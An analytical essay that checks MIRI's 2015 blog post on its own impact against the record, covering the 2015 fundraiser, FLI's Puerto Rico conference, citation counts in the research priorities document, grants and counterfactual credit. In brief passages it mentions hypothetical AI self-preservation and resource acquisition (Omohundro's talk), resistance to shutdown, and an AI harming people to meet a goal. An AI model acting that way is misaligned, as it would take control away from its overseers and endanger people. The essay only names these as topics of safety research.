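# MIRI's 2015 assessment of its own impact, checked against the record

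## What the post said and why it was written

On 10 August 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published *Assessing our past and potential impact*, a blog post about its own influence. MIRI studies the risk from AI systems smarter than people, and above all AI alignment, the problem of making advanced AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. MIRI wrote the post in reply to donors who already accepted that AI was worth worrying about and wanted to know why they should give to MIRI in particular. In it MIRI claims some credit for bringing long-term AI safety into the mainstream, defends its publication record and describes what future success would look like. Enough time has passed to check most of these claims.

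### MIRI up to 2015

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, under the name Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, the founders at first wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment.

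From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI mostly built an audience. It ran the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on the future of AI that began at Stanford University in 2006, and put much of its effort into the "rationality community", a loose network of people interested in reasoning better. It then gave up both activities. Singularity University bought the Summit in December 2012, and a new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, took over the rationality training. In January 2013, MIRI announced its present name and "a singular focus on research" (MIRI, 2013).

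In a strategy post from April 2013, MIRI (2013) explained why it was cutting back on publicity. It doubted that more outreach would add much, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge were taking up the job with a university prestige that MIRI could not match. It chose mathematics over research on strategy partly because a mathematician can work on a crisply stated problem without sharing MIRI's worries about AI. AI risk reached a wide public in 2014 and 2015, after MIRI had concluded that others were better placed to publicize it, so MIRI's credit for that attention has to rest largely on its older work, on ideas that other people spread, or on its new technical papers.

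### The summer 2015 fundraiser

Nate Soares, a MIRI researcher who had come from Google, became executive director in June 2015 and launched a six-week fundraiser in July. In earlier summers large donors had pledged to match what small donors gave. MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers* explains why the institute dropped this: the charity evaluator GiveWell and the writer Ben Kuhn had questioned whether matching works, and most of MIRI's large donors were happy to give regardless. In its place MIRI (2015) published five targets, with a plan attached to each:

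- $250,000 would pay for one to three more researchers, on top of the three on staff and two due to start that summer.
- $500,000 would bring the team to about ten, with one or two specialists in type theory, a field between mathematics and computer science.
- $1.5 million would pay for a full recruiting effort among top mathematicians, with more competitive job offers.
- $3 million would go to basic operations, conferences and a longer financial reserve.
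- $6 million would let MIRI split its research into several groups, each attacking alignment from a different angle.

The August assessment was one of a series of explanatory posts that accompanied the drive. It carries the byline of Rob Bensinger, then MIRI's outreach coordinator. MIRI's September newsletter, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) reprinted as *MIRI News* (2015), describes the series as joint work by the newsletter's writer and Soares, so it is fair to read the post as MIRI's own position.

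### What the donors asked

The questions came in after Soares (2015) made the case for MIRI in *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can with limited money. Soares argued that the new interest in AI safety might fade, or go entirely into short-term projects such as safer driverless cars, so a donation in 2015 would go further than one several years later.

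Maxwell Fritz, a quantitative trader, agreed that AI was a real concern but had no idea whether MIRI was the right group to work on it. He pointed out that MIRI's appeals relied on famous people who worried about AI rather than famous people who believed in MIRI. He thought a reader without expertise needed corroboration from "unaffiliated, impressive sources". He also asked why MIRI was still short of money if rich people and experts were all supportive.

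Tristan Tager, a graduate student in mathematics, wanted to know what MIRI had already done and why it was useful. Tager found the research agenda vague and warned that academics would distrust an institute that published its own papers without peer review. Tager's "much bigger question" was what MIRI would do that Google would not. Google had the money and the programmers, had recently bought several AI companies, and had set up an AI ethics board.

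### Bensinger's answers

Bensinger starts by conceding much of what Fritz suspected. He had no in-depth outside evaluation of MIRI's research to cite. The topic had reached national attention only in the previous six to twelve months, many computer scientists had known of it for only a few months, and authoritative judgments would probably take another year or two. He suggests that donors who want a detailed independent assessment wait for one, and adds that MIRI was looking into asking independent researchers for public feedback. For everyone else, the post offers two substitutes, MIRI's publication history and how prominently its ideas figure in scholarly discussion of AI risk. Both are reasonable to consider, but they measure how much attention the research has received, not whether it is correct.

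Bensinger credits Yudkowsky and FHI's founding director, Nick Bostrom, with much of the early development and popularisation of ideas about smarter-than-human AI. He credits the more recent success to MIRI; Bostrom and FHI; the physicist Max Tegmark and FLI; the AI textbook author Stuart Russell; and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of both FLI and CSER. His evidence is mainly citations in books and a newspaper article that names MIRI among four small institutes doing serious work on the problem. He also mentions, as a point in MIRI's favour, that Bostrom, Tegmark, Russell and Tallinn were all MIRI advisors. By Fritz's standard this counts against MIRI, because advisors are affiliated with it, however impressive or right they may be.

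Bensinger replies more fully to Tager's worry about self-publishing. He reports that reviewers had more than once rejected papers, commenting that the results were interesting but the AI motivation was too strange. The research programme, later known as the Agent Foundations agenda, consisted of seven papers on how an ideal reasoning agent should work. MIRI had self-published them so that people at an FLI conference in January could read and cite them. It was not submitting four of the seven for peer review, because they were overviews with few new results, and was submitting associated results instead. According to a later update to the post, one of the four, on value learning, did go through peer review, and MIRI presented it at a workshop in 2016. Bensinger counts seven peer-reviewed papers since early 2014.

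Bensinger defines success partly as reaching the fundraising targets and growing the team. Those are measures of MIRI's resources, and a donor can learn little from them about the research it produces. His two other measures are better. They are "a few high-quality publications in elite venues" and progress on the technical problems MIRI had chosen, as judged by its own researchers and by the wider AI community. Large-scale progress would mean finding solutions in principle, though not yet practical methods, for problems that nobody knows how to solve even in principle. The post sets no number of papers, list of venues or deadline for the technical work, so a later judge has some latitude.

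The last answer concerns the funding gap, the difference between the money an organisation has and the money it says it could use well. Bensinger writes that large donors move slowly and that this was MIRI's first fundraiser of the year. FLI had just awarded about $7 million in grants, funded by Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell and is now called Coefficient Giving. MIRI's main award, the fourth-largest project grant, was $83,000 a year for three years. That would cover less than 5% of MIRI's planned annual budget at the end of 2015, which was $1,825,000, so the figures support Bensinger's answer.

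Soares answered the Google question four days later in *What Sets MIRI Apart?* (MIRI, 2015), saying that MIRI would do the fundamental theoretical research. He argued that companies follow profits over the short and medium term, academics follow problems that look tractable, and AI researchers in both groups had learned from past disappointments to avoid talk of general intelligence. He did not expect smarter-than-human AI within a decade and would not bet on any one company to build it first, so he favoured tools that every developer could use. His evidence was his own conversations with industry researchers. Some called MIRI's questions important, some thought the tools impossible to build, and some asked why anyone needed them, but none were working on them. This supports the claim that the field was empty, but leaves open whether others had overlooked something valuable or had looked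 and judged it unpromising. The third reaction suggests that at least some leaned towards the latter.

### Credit and difference

Tager's question about Google comes close to asking for MIRI's counterfactual impact, which *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) expresses as the value of the world minus its value without the agent, here MIRI. Shared credit is a looser idea, because it goes to everyone who contributed to a result and does not show what any one of them changed.

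Suppose a car is stuck in snow and needs two people to push it out. If exactly two neighbours turn up, the car would have stayed stuck without either one, so each has a counterfactual impact of one rescued car. If three turn up, the car would have got out without any one of them, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero, though the driver still thanks them all.

Adding up the individual impacts gives two rescued cars in the first case and none in the second. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* argues that this is not a paradox, because what one person changed and what the group changed are separate questions, each with its own comparison. The essay also warns that the comparison has to allow for how other people would have reacted, which matters for any organisation with allies. If a third neighbour was watching from a window and would have come down if only one person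 had appeared, neither of the two who pushed made the difference they seemed to make.

Sempere prefers the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages what each person adds over every order in which the group could have assembled. The shares always add up to the total, so each neighbour gets half a car in the first case and a third in the second. Applying it to MIRI, though, would require knowing what FHI, FLI, Russell and the rest would have achieved in every combination, with and without MIRI. Evaluators of public programmes face a similar difficulty when results take years and involve many actors, so the World Bank's *Quality Guidance for Contribution Analysis in Practice* aims for credible accounts of how a programme contributed to change.

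Bensinger gives no estimate, numerical or qualitative, of what would have happened without MIRI. MIRI did consider this kind of question when choosing its research. One of its reasons for avoiding work on present-day AI systems was that such work was likely to happen regardless of its efforts. The post never applies the same test to the influence MIRI had already had.

The August post also mentions FLI's January conference in Puerto Rico only once, to explain the hurry to self-publish. Soares made bolder claims in July in another post in the series, MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015). It treats the conference as the turning point for the field and traces much of the new momentum, "by one path or another", to early summits, blogs and research. Bensinger did not make those claims in the August post, so it is unfair to judge the post by them.

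The table sorts the August post's main claims by the kind of evidence that could settle them.

| Claim in the August post | Kind | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The 2009 edition of the leading AI textbook and Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* cite Yudkowsky's ideas prominently | Checkable fact | The text of the two books |
| FLI's research priorities document, the paper that accompanied its 2015 open letter, includes MIRI's technical agenda | Checkable fact | The document's passages and reference list |
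| MIRI has published seven peer-reviewed papers since early 2014 | Checkable fact | Conference proceedings, separating main programmes from workshops |
| No other research organisation known to Bensinger claims to specialise in early technical work on alignment | Checkable fact | Other groups' staff, grants and papers in 2015 |
| Yudkowsky and Bostrom are responsible for much of the early development and popularisation of ideas about AI risk | Shared credit | Dated writings, and where later figures say they met the ideas |
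| MIRI, FHI, FLI, Russell, Tallinn and others share the credit for the recent success | Shared credit | Records of who did what, and testimony from people with no tie to MIRI |
| Authoritative outside judgments will probably take a year or two | Forecast | Independent reviews from 2016 and 2017 |
| Papers on alignment will become easier to publish, and MIRI will aim for elite venues | Forecast and plan | MIRI's later publication list |
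| MIRI can move neglected problems from "unsolved in principle" to "solved in principle" | Forecast | Later results, and what outside researchers made of them |
| Large grants may well close the funding gap in the coming years | Forecast | MIRI's later accounts |
| A donation in 2015 will probably achieve much more than one several years later | Forecast | Partly what the early money bought; the rest is counterfactual |

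The rows where MIRI shares credit are harder to assess because documents can confirm that MIRI was one of the contributors, but even if they are all accurate, its counterfactual impact could have been anything from very large to nearly nothing.

### What the fundraiser raised

The drive closed at the end of August. MIRI's *Our summer fundraising drive is complete!* (2015) reports a total of $631,957 from 263 donors, the most the institute had raised in one campaign. That met the first two targets and fell about $868,000 short of the third. Malo Bourgon (2016), in MIRI's review of the year, corrects the total to $632,011 and reports contributions of $1,584,109 for all of 2015, up 28% on the year before. The post appeared more than three weeks into the campaign, and the published totals don't show whether Bensinger's answers persuaded anyone to give.

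MIRI kept using them anyway. In December it opened a winter fundraiser with targets from $150,000 to $6 million. It raised $328,148, passing the first target but missing the second, $450,000. MIRI (2015) gave four reasons in its appeal for believing it was well placed to make progress. One was that it had "already had a significant influence on the debate about long-run AI outcomes". As evidence, it linked to the August post, in which Bensinger had divided the credit for the recent success among MIRI, two other institutes and several named individuals.

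## What MIRI contributed to the Puerto Rico conference and the open letter

MIRI's boldest claims about its own influence concern FLI's January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, and appear in posts from around the time of the August assessment. In *An Astounding Year*, MIRI recalls that fewer than five people had been working full-time on alignment a year earlier, and says the research priorities document from the conference "cites MIRI's past work extensively". Soares wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the document drew heavily on MIRI's work, and MIRI repeated this in *MIRI's 2015 Winter Fundraiser* (2015).

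MIRI had been more modest in the spring. Its *2014 review* (2015), published in March, says that MIRI did less outreach in 2014 than before, and that public attention to its concerns grew massively "due mostly to the efforts of others", chiefly Bostrom, Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking, CSER and FLI. Since 2013 MIRI had concentrated on technical problems and left the public, policymakers and funders to FHI, CSER and FLI, though a footnote says the actual division of labour was less tidy. MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) also attributes the continued growth of interest to the response to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and to FLI's conference. If this account is right, MIRI probably had little to do with running the conference and contributed much more to the research topics that came out of it.

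### The organisers and the programme

The conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", ran from 2 to 5 January 2015 in San Juan. The organisers admitted no journalists and barred participants from sharing each other's remarks without permission, so the public record shows who spoke and on what subject but little of what they said. The best source, the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), gives the full programme.

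A scientific committee of eleven oversaw the event. Its members were the three founders of the AI company DeepMind (Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman), Peter Norvig of Google, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and six academics, including Russell and Tegmark. None of them worked for MIRI, and neither did any of the seven local organisers. Jaan Tallinn, FLI and CSER provided the money and organisational support.

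MIRI did have ties to some of these people. Tallinn was one of three donors who together put up $200,000 in matching funds for MIRI's summer 2014 fundraiser, and Bensinger's August post lists Tallinn and Tegmark as MIRI advisors. Russell and another committee member, Bart Selman of Cornell University, became advisors only in June and July 2015, so their roles are not evidence that MIRI shaped the conference. More likely, the conference helped MIRI recruit them.

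Most of the programme dealt with subjects outside MIRI's specialism: jobs and the economy, law and ethics, and how and when researchers might build human-level AI. One three-hour session on the Sunday afternoon was about the "intelligence explosion", rapid self-improvement that could make AI systems far more capable than people. Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk gave the talks. Yudkowsky sat on the panel with Legg, the roboticist Murray Shanahan and the novelist Vernor Vinge. One question on the programme was whether "friendly AI", a phrase MIRI had long used for its own subject, was possible. The programme lists 17 speakers over the three days, none from MIRI. Soares and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, also attended.

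Soares's recollection in *An Astounding Year* is consistent with MIRI having played a minor role. He "stepped off the plane expecting to field objections" to the idea that superintelligent machines pose a serious risk, and was surprised to find a consensus forming quickly. If MIRI had spent the previous months building that consensus, he would have expected it. His surprise doesn't rule out the post's looser claim that years of early summits, blogs and research had helped make the consensus possible, and a list of speakers isn't enough to confirm or refute that claim.

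### The research priorities document

Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, a researcher at FHI, drafted the document, with major input from Janos Kramar and Richard Mallah, two of the conference's local organisers. No one from MIRI drafted it, but Muehlhauser is one of 17 people thanked by name for feedback in the January version. Like MIRI, FHI described its own part generously. Its website lists the conference under the heading "Organizer / technical agenda author" (Future of Humanity Institute, 2015). Dewey's role makes "technical agenda author" accurate, but "Organizer" is harder to reconcile with FLI's page, which lists no one from FHI on the committee or among the local organisers.

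MIRI contributed mainly through its papers. On 23 December 2014, ten days before the conference opened, it released an overview of its research agenda. *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists six supporting papers, one for each of six problems. MIRI self-published the set so that people at the conference could cite it. The drafters had already started work by then, since their bibliography includes a website they consulted on 27 November. They either added MIRI's papers late or saw them before publication, and both possibilities suggest direct contact with MIRI.

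*Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark 2015), dated 23 January, lists 95 references, of which eight are MIRI papers. The version published in *AI Magazine* at the end of the year, and online under the same title as Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), has 85 references, including the same eight. These are all seven agenda papers and a 2014 workshop paper on cooperation between computer programs. The workshop paper's lead author, Patrick LaVictoire, joined MIRI's staff only in March 2015, but Yudkowsky and another MIRI researcher were co-authors, and MIRI counts the paper as its own. Excluding it would reduce the count to seven, while adding papers by Nik Weaver and Daniel Hintze, who were visiting researchers at MIRI in 2014, would raise it to ten.

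MIRI's eight papers make up about 9% of the published reference list, which hardly justifies "heavily", but all eight are cited in the document's long-term part, which deals with systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks. That part introduces 35 references in the published version and 37 in the January one, so MIRI's share is between a fifth and a quarter, more than any other group's. The next most cited authors have three papers each. The short-term part, which covers employment, law, ethics, privacy, autonomous weapons and the reliability of near-future systems, cites no MIRI papers.

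The table sets MIRI's six problems beside the corresponding passages in the published version.

| Problem in MIRI's agenda | Research the document recommends | MIRI papers cited there | Other works cited there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vingean reflection: how an agent can trust a smarter successor | Verifying systems that modify themselves | 1 | 3 |
| Decision theory: how an ideal agent should choose | Decisions by a system whose behaviour is correlated with that of other agents or its environment | 2 | 3 |
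| Realistic world-models: how an agent can model a world that contains it | Reasoning by agents embedded in their environments | 1 | 1 |
| Logical uncertainty: how to reason about unproven consequences of one's beliefs | The same problem | 1 | 0 |
| Value learning: how a system can learn what people value | Aligning a system's values with people's | 2 | 0 |
| Corrigibility: how to build a system that accepts correction | Systems that do not resist shutdown or a change of purpose | 1 | 0, with 3 on related theory |

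All six problems appear, and for three of them MIRI's papers are the only works the drafters cite when introducing the problem. The drafters also adopted some of MIRI's vocabulary. They credit the word "corrigible" to a MIRI paper, and the January version ends with the hope that AI will remain "aligned with human interests", a phrase from the title of MIRI's overview. These overlaps are stronger evidence of influence than a count of citations, since authors can cite a paper in passing without adopting its questions.

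The drafters relied less on MIRI for solutions. On value alignment, they cite MIRI for the difficulty of the problem and then suggest inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers someone's preferences from their behaviour. They cite two papers on that method that Russell wrote or co-wrote around 2000. Near the end of the long-term part, they name MIRI as an example of a group whose existing approaches new research could "extend or critique", but they don't endorse those approaches.

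Counting only papers can obscure Bostrom's influence. Russell and colleagues cite his book *Superintelligence* at six points in the long-term part, on subjects from reward manipulation to containing a dangerous system, and cite no MIRI paper more than twice. They also present the whole document as a continuation of a panel on long-term AI futures that Horvitz and Selman chaired in 2008 and 2009 for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society.

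"Past work" is a misleading description of the eight papers. MIRI prepared seven of them for the conference, and neither reference list contains anything that MIRI published before 2014. Yudkowsky appears only as a co-author of two of the eight, and none of the essays and papers that made him known are cited. *An Astounding Year* says that the document cited MIRI's past work extensively, and a few paragraphs later that long-standing support had made the year's progress possible. A donor who read this could easily have concluded that the citations were for a decade of research. They are better evidence that MIRI made a real contribution, partly through good timing, by having a well-organised set of papers ready.

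In a talk at MIRI's 2007 Singularity Summit, Stephen Omohundro argued that an AI system with almost any goal would tend to protect itself and acquire resources, because both help it to reach the goal. Russell and colleagues cite the talk three times in their 2015 document. These citations link the document to an early summit, but a single talk isn't enough to support MIRI's claim about "a sizable amount" of the field's momentum.

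MIRI soon began to use the citations as evidence of wider interest. In February 2015, a reader of *MIRI's technical agenda*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether the papers had attracted much attention from mainstream AI researchers. The reply was that FLI's document referred to seven of them, and that it was a bit too early to guess at their broader effect on academia. That caution was sensible, because Russell was the only one of the three drafters who was a leading figure in mainstream AI. Tegmark was a physicist who ran FLI, and Dewey worked at an institute that already studied the same risks. The citations therefore show that MIRI had reached Russell and a small circle around him, but they are little evidence of interest in the rest of the field.

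### What the signatories agreed to

The document reached its audience through the open letter. When CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reproduced the letter on 11 January, more than 70 people had signed it, including Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, DeepMind's founders, and Thomas Dietterich, the president of the AAAI. FLI's review of its year, *2015* (Conn, 2015), reports that about 80 people attended the conference and that essentially all of them had signed by the end. The number of signatories later passed 8,000. *January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015) lists about 15 news outlets that covered the letter within the month.

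The open letter was easy to sign. It says that AI is advancing, that its benefits could be huge and that research should help to avoid the pitfalls, and it recommends more work on making AI systems "robust and beneficial". It does not mention superintelligence, human extinction or MIRI. The details were in an attached document, which covered self-driving cars and unemployment well before MIRI's problems. People could have signed because they shared MIRI's main concern, that people might lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves, or only because they wanted technology to be reliable.

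After attending the Puerto Rico conference, GiveWell remained uncertain how far the open letter's signatories saw themselves as supporting research on loss of control. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, its August 2015 overview, explains that GiveWell had been trying to find out why mainstream computer scientists had engaged so little with the arguments for AI risk. GiveWell paused most of that investigation when it learned that FLI was planning a conference on the topic.

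GiveWell concluded that the answer made little difference to its decision. If the signatories did mean to support such research, their expertise was a reason to take the risk more seriously. If they had signed without thinking about it, then well-placed experts were failing to examine the question, which was a reason for someone else to prepare. The second half of this argument is weak, because experts may also ignore a question when they see nothing in it worth examining. It also can't support MIRI's claim to influence, because if many signatories had not considered loss of control, the letter is poor evidence that MIRI's ideas had persuaded the field.

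GiveWell gives MIRI some credit elsewhere in the overview. It traces two of its reasons for concern, both about how human intelligence came to dominate other species, to Yudkowsky and Bostrom, who were the first to make these arguments as far as GiveWell knew. Its sources also include records of conversations with MIRI in 2011, 2013 and 2014, so MIRI had been making its case to GiveWell well before Puerto Rico. However, GiveWell had a connection to MIRI, since Muehlhauser had left MIRI in June to work at GiveWell. In the overview, GiveWell recommends a collection of replies to sceptics that he had compiled, but notes that he did not write it as part of his job.

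### The grants

Shortly after the conference, Musk promised the Future of Life Institute (FLI) $10 million for research. FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched* quotes the reason he gave at the time, which was that leading AI researchers were saying safety mattered and he agreed with them. On this account, he was persuaded by who had signed the letter. Russell, Dietterich and DeepMind's founders had that kind of authority and MIRI did not. Musk was already worried about AI, however, and had spoken about it publicly in 2014.

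FLI opened applications on 22 January and received about 300, requesting a total of nearly $100 million. GiveWell worked closely with FLI during the review and decided that the good proposals were worth more than the money available. GiveWell added $1,186,000, according to its *Future of Life Institute grant*. On 1 July FLI announced awards of about $7 million to 37 teams. FLI's later *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives the total as $6.5 million.

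MIRI won $299,310, or about 4% of the announced total. Of this, $250,000 was for its own research over three years and $49,310 was for AI Impacts, a project that studies when advanced AI might arrive and what it might do. MIRI researchers were also to collaborate on two grants to other people: $227,212 to Owain Evans at FHI, for algorithms that learn human preferences from imperfect human choices, and $36,750 to Ramana Kumar at Cambridge, for work on self-reference in software that checks proofs. Even with these two grants counted in full, MIRI had a part in only about 8% of the money. Bostrom's new research centre received $1.5 million, six times MIRI's main award. The winter appeal's statement that MIRI received "some of the largest grants" is true of the $250,000 award, which was the fourth-largest project grant, but not of the AI Impacts grant.

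The grant does show how the citations could help MIRI. The abstract of MIRI's project begins with the priorities document's call for research on systems that surpass human performance. It then proposes work on corrigible agents, agents embedded in their environments and cooperation between agents. The document cites MIRI's papers on all three topics. MIRI had helped to define the purpose of FLI's programme, and could then apply to it for money to do that work. But FLI also funded the Swiss laboratory IDSIA to take a different approach. IDSIA argued in its proposal that mathematical proofs about self-improving machines rest on unrealistic assumptions, and that researchers should instead test such machines as they learn from experience.

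## What would have happened without MIRI

In the August post, MIRI cites a textbook, a book and an article as evidence of its wider influence, all of which predate the conference. Even if all of this evidence is accurate, AI researchers might still have taken up the subject around 2015 without MIRI, because other people, some of them inside the field, were pushing for the same thing.

### The textbook, the book and the article

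*Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, is the standard AI textbook. According to MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI*, 1,200 universities used it, and it was the 22nd most-cited publication in computer science. The 2009 edition was the first to mention friendly AI or cite Yudkowsky, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In that edition, Russell and Norvig discuss six risks of AI. They give a paragraph or two to each of the first five, which include unemployment and misuse, and three and a half pages to the sixth, that success in AI might end the human race.

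Russell and Norvig draw on several people there, including Yudkowsky. They take the idea of an intelligence explosion from the mathematician I. J. Good, who described it in 1965. Their examples of dangerous programs are Omohundro's chess program and one from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, which takes over the Earth's resources to build computers for solving a mathematical problem. They draw on Yudkowsky for the problem of design. He argued that engineers should build in a desire not to harm people from the start, while expecting their design to have flaws and the system to change as it learns. So the post's word "prominently" is fair. Without Yudkowsky, Russell and Norvig could have described the danger almost as well, but would have had less to say about building a safe system.

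This is fairly independent evidence, since Russell became a MIRI advisor only in 2015. But the textbook cites Yudkowsky's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom co-edited, so Bostrom deserves some of the credit for the citation.

Bostrom's book, *Superintelligence*, is much less independent. It uses Yudkowsky's point that people picture a village idiot and Einstein at opposite ends of the scale of intelligence, although the two are almost in the same place on a scale of all possible minds. A machine could therefore pass from one to the other quickly and appear to have made a sudden leap. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had been close for years. FHI sponsored the blog where Yudkowsky wrote many of his best-known essays between 2006 and 2009, and in 2014 they published a chapter together on the ethics of AI.

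The article that names MIRI among four small institutes appeared in *The Huffington Post* in early 2014, under the names of Russell, Tegmark, Stephen Hawking and the physicist Frank Wilczek. Tegmark co-founded another of the institutes, FLI, and Wilczek was on the participant list FLI posted on its website for its launch event at MIT that May (Future of Life Institute, 2014). At least two of the four authors therefore had ties to an institute they were recommending. The article is useful evidence that the field was nearly empty, and any one group is more likely to have mattered in a nearly empty field. It contains no opinion on whether MIRI's research was good.

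Bostrom, Tegmark, Russell and Tallinn were all MIRI advisors, and many people in their circle were in regular contact with MIRI about its decisions. These ties matter less when the question is who influenced these people. Tallinn donated to MIRI, so he would be a poor choice to review its papers, but he is still the best source on where he got his own views.

### How the subject reached Puerto Rico

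The strongest case that MIRI made a difference rests on its influence on Tallinn. In the August post, MIRI reports that he cites it as a key source for his views on AI risk. Timelines dates his first matching campaign for MIRI to the winter of 2010–11, when he and Edwin Evans offered to match up to $125,000 in donations. A few months later he was discussing MIRI's work with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell. Tallinn later co-founded CSER and FLI, which joined him in backing the conference.

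Each of these steps happened, but it is much less clear that each depended on the one before. Tallinn could have met the same ideas in Bostrom's work. Tegmark might have found another donor for a meeting of about 80 people.

In *The Scouts*, a 2025 episode of the podcast *The Last Invention*, Tegmark explained why he held the conference. He remembers a "completely dysfunctional" conversation. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others outside AI research were raising concerns, while AI researchers either ignored the subject or felt threatened and feared for their funding. The two sides hardly talked, and each thought the other crazy or reckless. Bostrom recalls in the same episode that academia had ignored the problem completely, and that the conference was meant to get the two communities to listen to each other.

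On this account, MIRI helped create one of the two sides, and without it Tegmark would have had less to bring together. But in more than a decade that side had failed to win over the researchers, and it took someone acceptable to both sides to do so. Tegmark and Bostrom were speaking ten years later, and Tegmark has an obvious interest in presenting a meeting he organised as important. Still, neither has any apparent reason to play down Yudkowsky's part.

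Other projects depended less on MIRI. Horvitz and Selman's AAAI panel of 2008–09 came from the field's leadership, and in December 2014, weeks before the Puerto Rico conference, Horvitz launched the One Hundred Year Study on AI at Stanford. These projects would probably have kept researchers thinking about AI's effects on society. They are a weaker substitute for MIRI on its particular concern, because the panel was mostly sceptical about an intelligence explosion and any large-scale loss of control.

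Bostrom needed no introduction to the subject either. He published a paper on superintelligence in 1998, two years before MIRI existed.

Russell is a harder case. In 2013 he organised a panel on the impacts of AI at IJCAI, one of the field's main conferences, and only one of the four other panellists, Anders Sandberg, came from FHI. In Mindscape's *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, a podcast interview from 2020, he builds his case from the way AI researchers already work:

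- They build machines that optimise whatever objective people give them.
- People can't state their objectives completely, as King Midas found when he asked for everything he touched to turn to gold.
- A more capable machine will therefore do more damage with a faulty objective.

A powerful system told to return carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial level could do so by killing the people who produce the gas. If its makers forbid it to kill anyone, it could spend decades persuading people not to have children.

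An AI researcher could reach this argument without having heard of MIRI. But Russell also compares humanity's position with that of chimpanzees, who lost control of their future to a more intelligent species. GiveWell traced that kind of argument to Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and Russell had read Yudkowsky by 2009. He may have taken the comparison from them or thought of it himself, but it is easy to imagine him worrying about AI without MIRI.

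MIRI has better evidence for its influence on a funder. In 2016, Open Philanthropy wrote that informal conversations with MIRI over several years had contributed to its decision to investigate AI risk and eventually to make it a focus area. This is first-hand testimony, but it leaves open how much the conversations contributed and whether Open Philanthropy would have taken up the subject a little later anyway, for instance after FLI's conference.

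The evidence suggests that without MIRI, researchers would still have turned to AI safety within a few years of 2015, but would have given less attention to loss of control at first and had fewer well-defined problems to work on.

### Estimating the delay

An invented example shows what such a judgement implies. Suppose that without MIRI, the shift of 2015 had a 30% chance of coming at the same time, a 50% chance of coming one year later, and a 20% chance of coming three years later. Multiplying each delay by its probability and adding the results gives an expected delay of 1.1 years. The figures in the table are also invented.

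| Assumptions | Calculation | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|
| 30% no delay, 50% one year, 20% three years | 0 + 0.5 + 0.6 | 1.1 years |
| Other routes were stronger: 60% no delay, 30% one year, 10% three years | 0 + 0.3 + 0.3 | 0.6 years |
| The worst case is longer: 30% no delay, 50% one year, 20% ten years | 0 + 0.5 + 2.0 | 2.5 years |
| MIRI may have put people off: 20% one year *earlier*, 10% no delay, 50% one year, 20% three years | −0.2 + 0 + 0.5 + 0.6 | 0.9 years |

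The answer depends most on the worst case, a long delay. The 20% chance of a long delay accounts for more than half of the total in the first row and four-fifths in the third. This is also the case with the least evidence. Russell's panel in 2013, Bostrom's early start and the progress of AI itself, which was bound to attract attention, all count against a ten-year delay. Someone who thinks that Bostrom and Tallinn would have achieved little without Yudkowsky will give the long delay more weight.

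When applied to every contributor, the same method can assign more than 100% of the credit. Suppose the shift would have come 1.1 years later without MIRI, and also 1.1 years later without Tallinn, without Bostrom or without Tegmark. Their separate contributions add up to 4.4 years. If removing all four would have delayed the shift by only three years, their shares come to about 147% of the total. Each figure is still correct for one contributor taken alone, as with the two neighbours who are both needed to push a car out of the snow. The overlap is clearest in Tallinn's case. If Yudkowsky persuaded Tallinn and Tallinn then made the conference possible, both can claim the same year, and a donor who rewarded everyone in full would pay for that year twice.

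Donors in August 2015 had another reason for caution. MIRI had by then handed outreach to others, and a new donation would mostly pay for mathematics. Any influence MIRI had gained through essays and summits was relevant only as evidence of its ability to be useful in the future.

### What people who knew MIRI thought

In a 2013 online discussion, Carl Shulman, a researcher who had worked for MIRI, made one of the few explicit comparisons with a world without it. He thought the whole effort to reduce AI risk had a small-to-medium probability of making an astronomical difference to the future. He thought MIRI's own share had to be far smaller because MIRI was tiny compared with the AI industry and governments, its approach might turn out to be irrelevant, advanced AI might be too far off for its work to matter, and other people might do the same work later. He also said MIRI might contribute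 to progress in AI, which would make it unclear whether some of its effects were good or bad. He still believed that MIRI's existence had reduced the risk, though by less than a "medium probability" such as 10%.

That leaves a very wide range, since reductions of one percentage point and of a millionth of a point would both fit. Shulman's view was more modest than one might expect from someone with ties to MIRI.

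In the same discussion, Yudkowsky rejected the demand for probabilities, writing that he had no idea how to estimate them. In his view, successes come through opportunities that nobody foresaw, and people find those opportunities by working directly on the hardest part of a problem instead of hoping that someone else will solve it. This may be good advice for choosing what to work on, but it is an unsatisfying answer to a donor, because a group could follow it faithfully and still make no difference.

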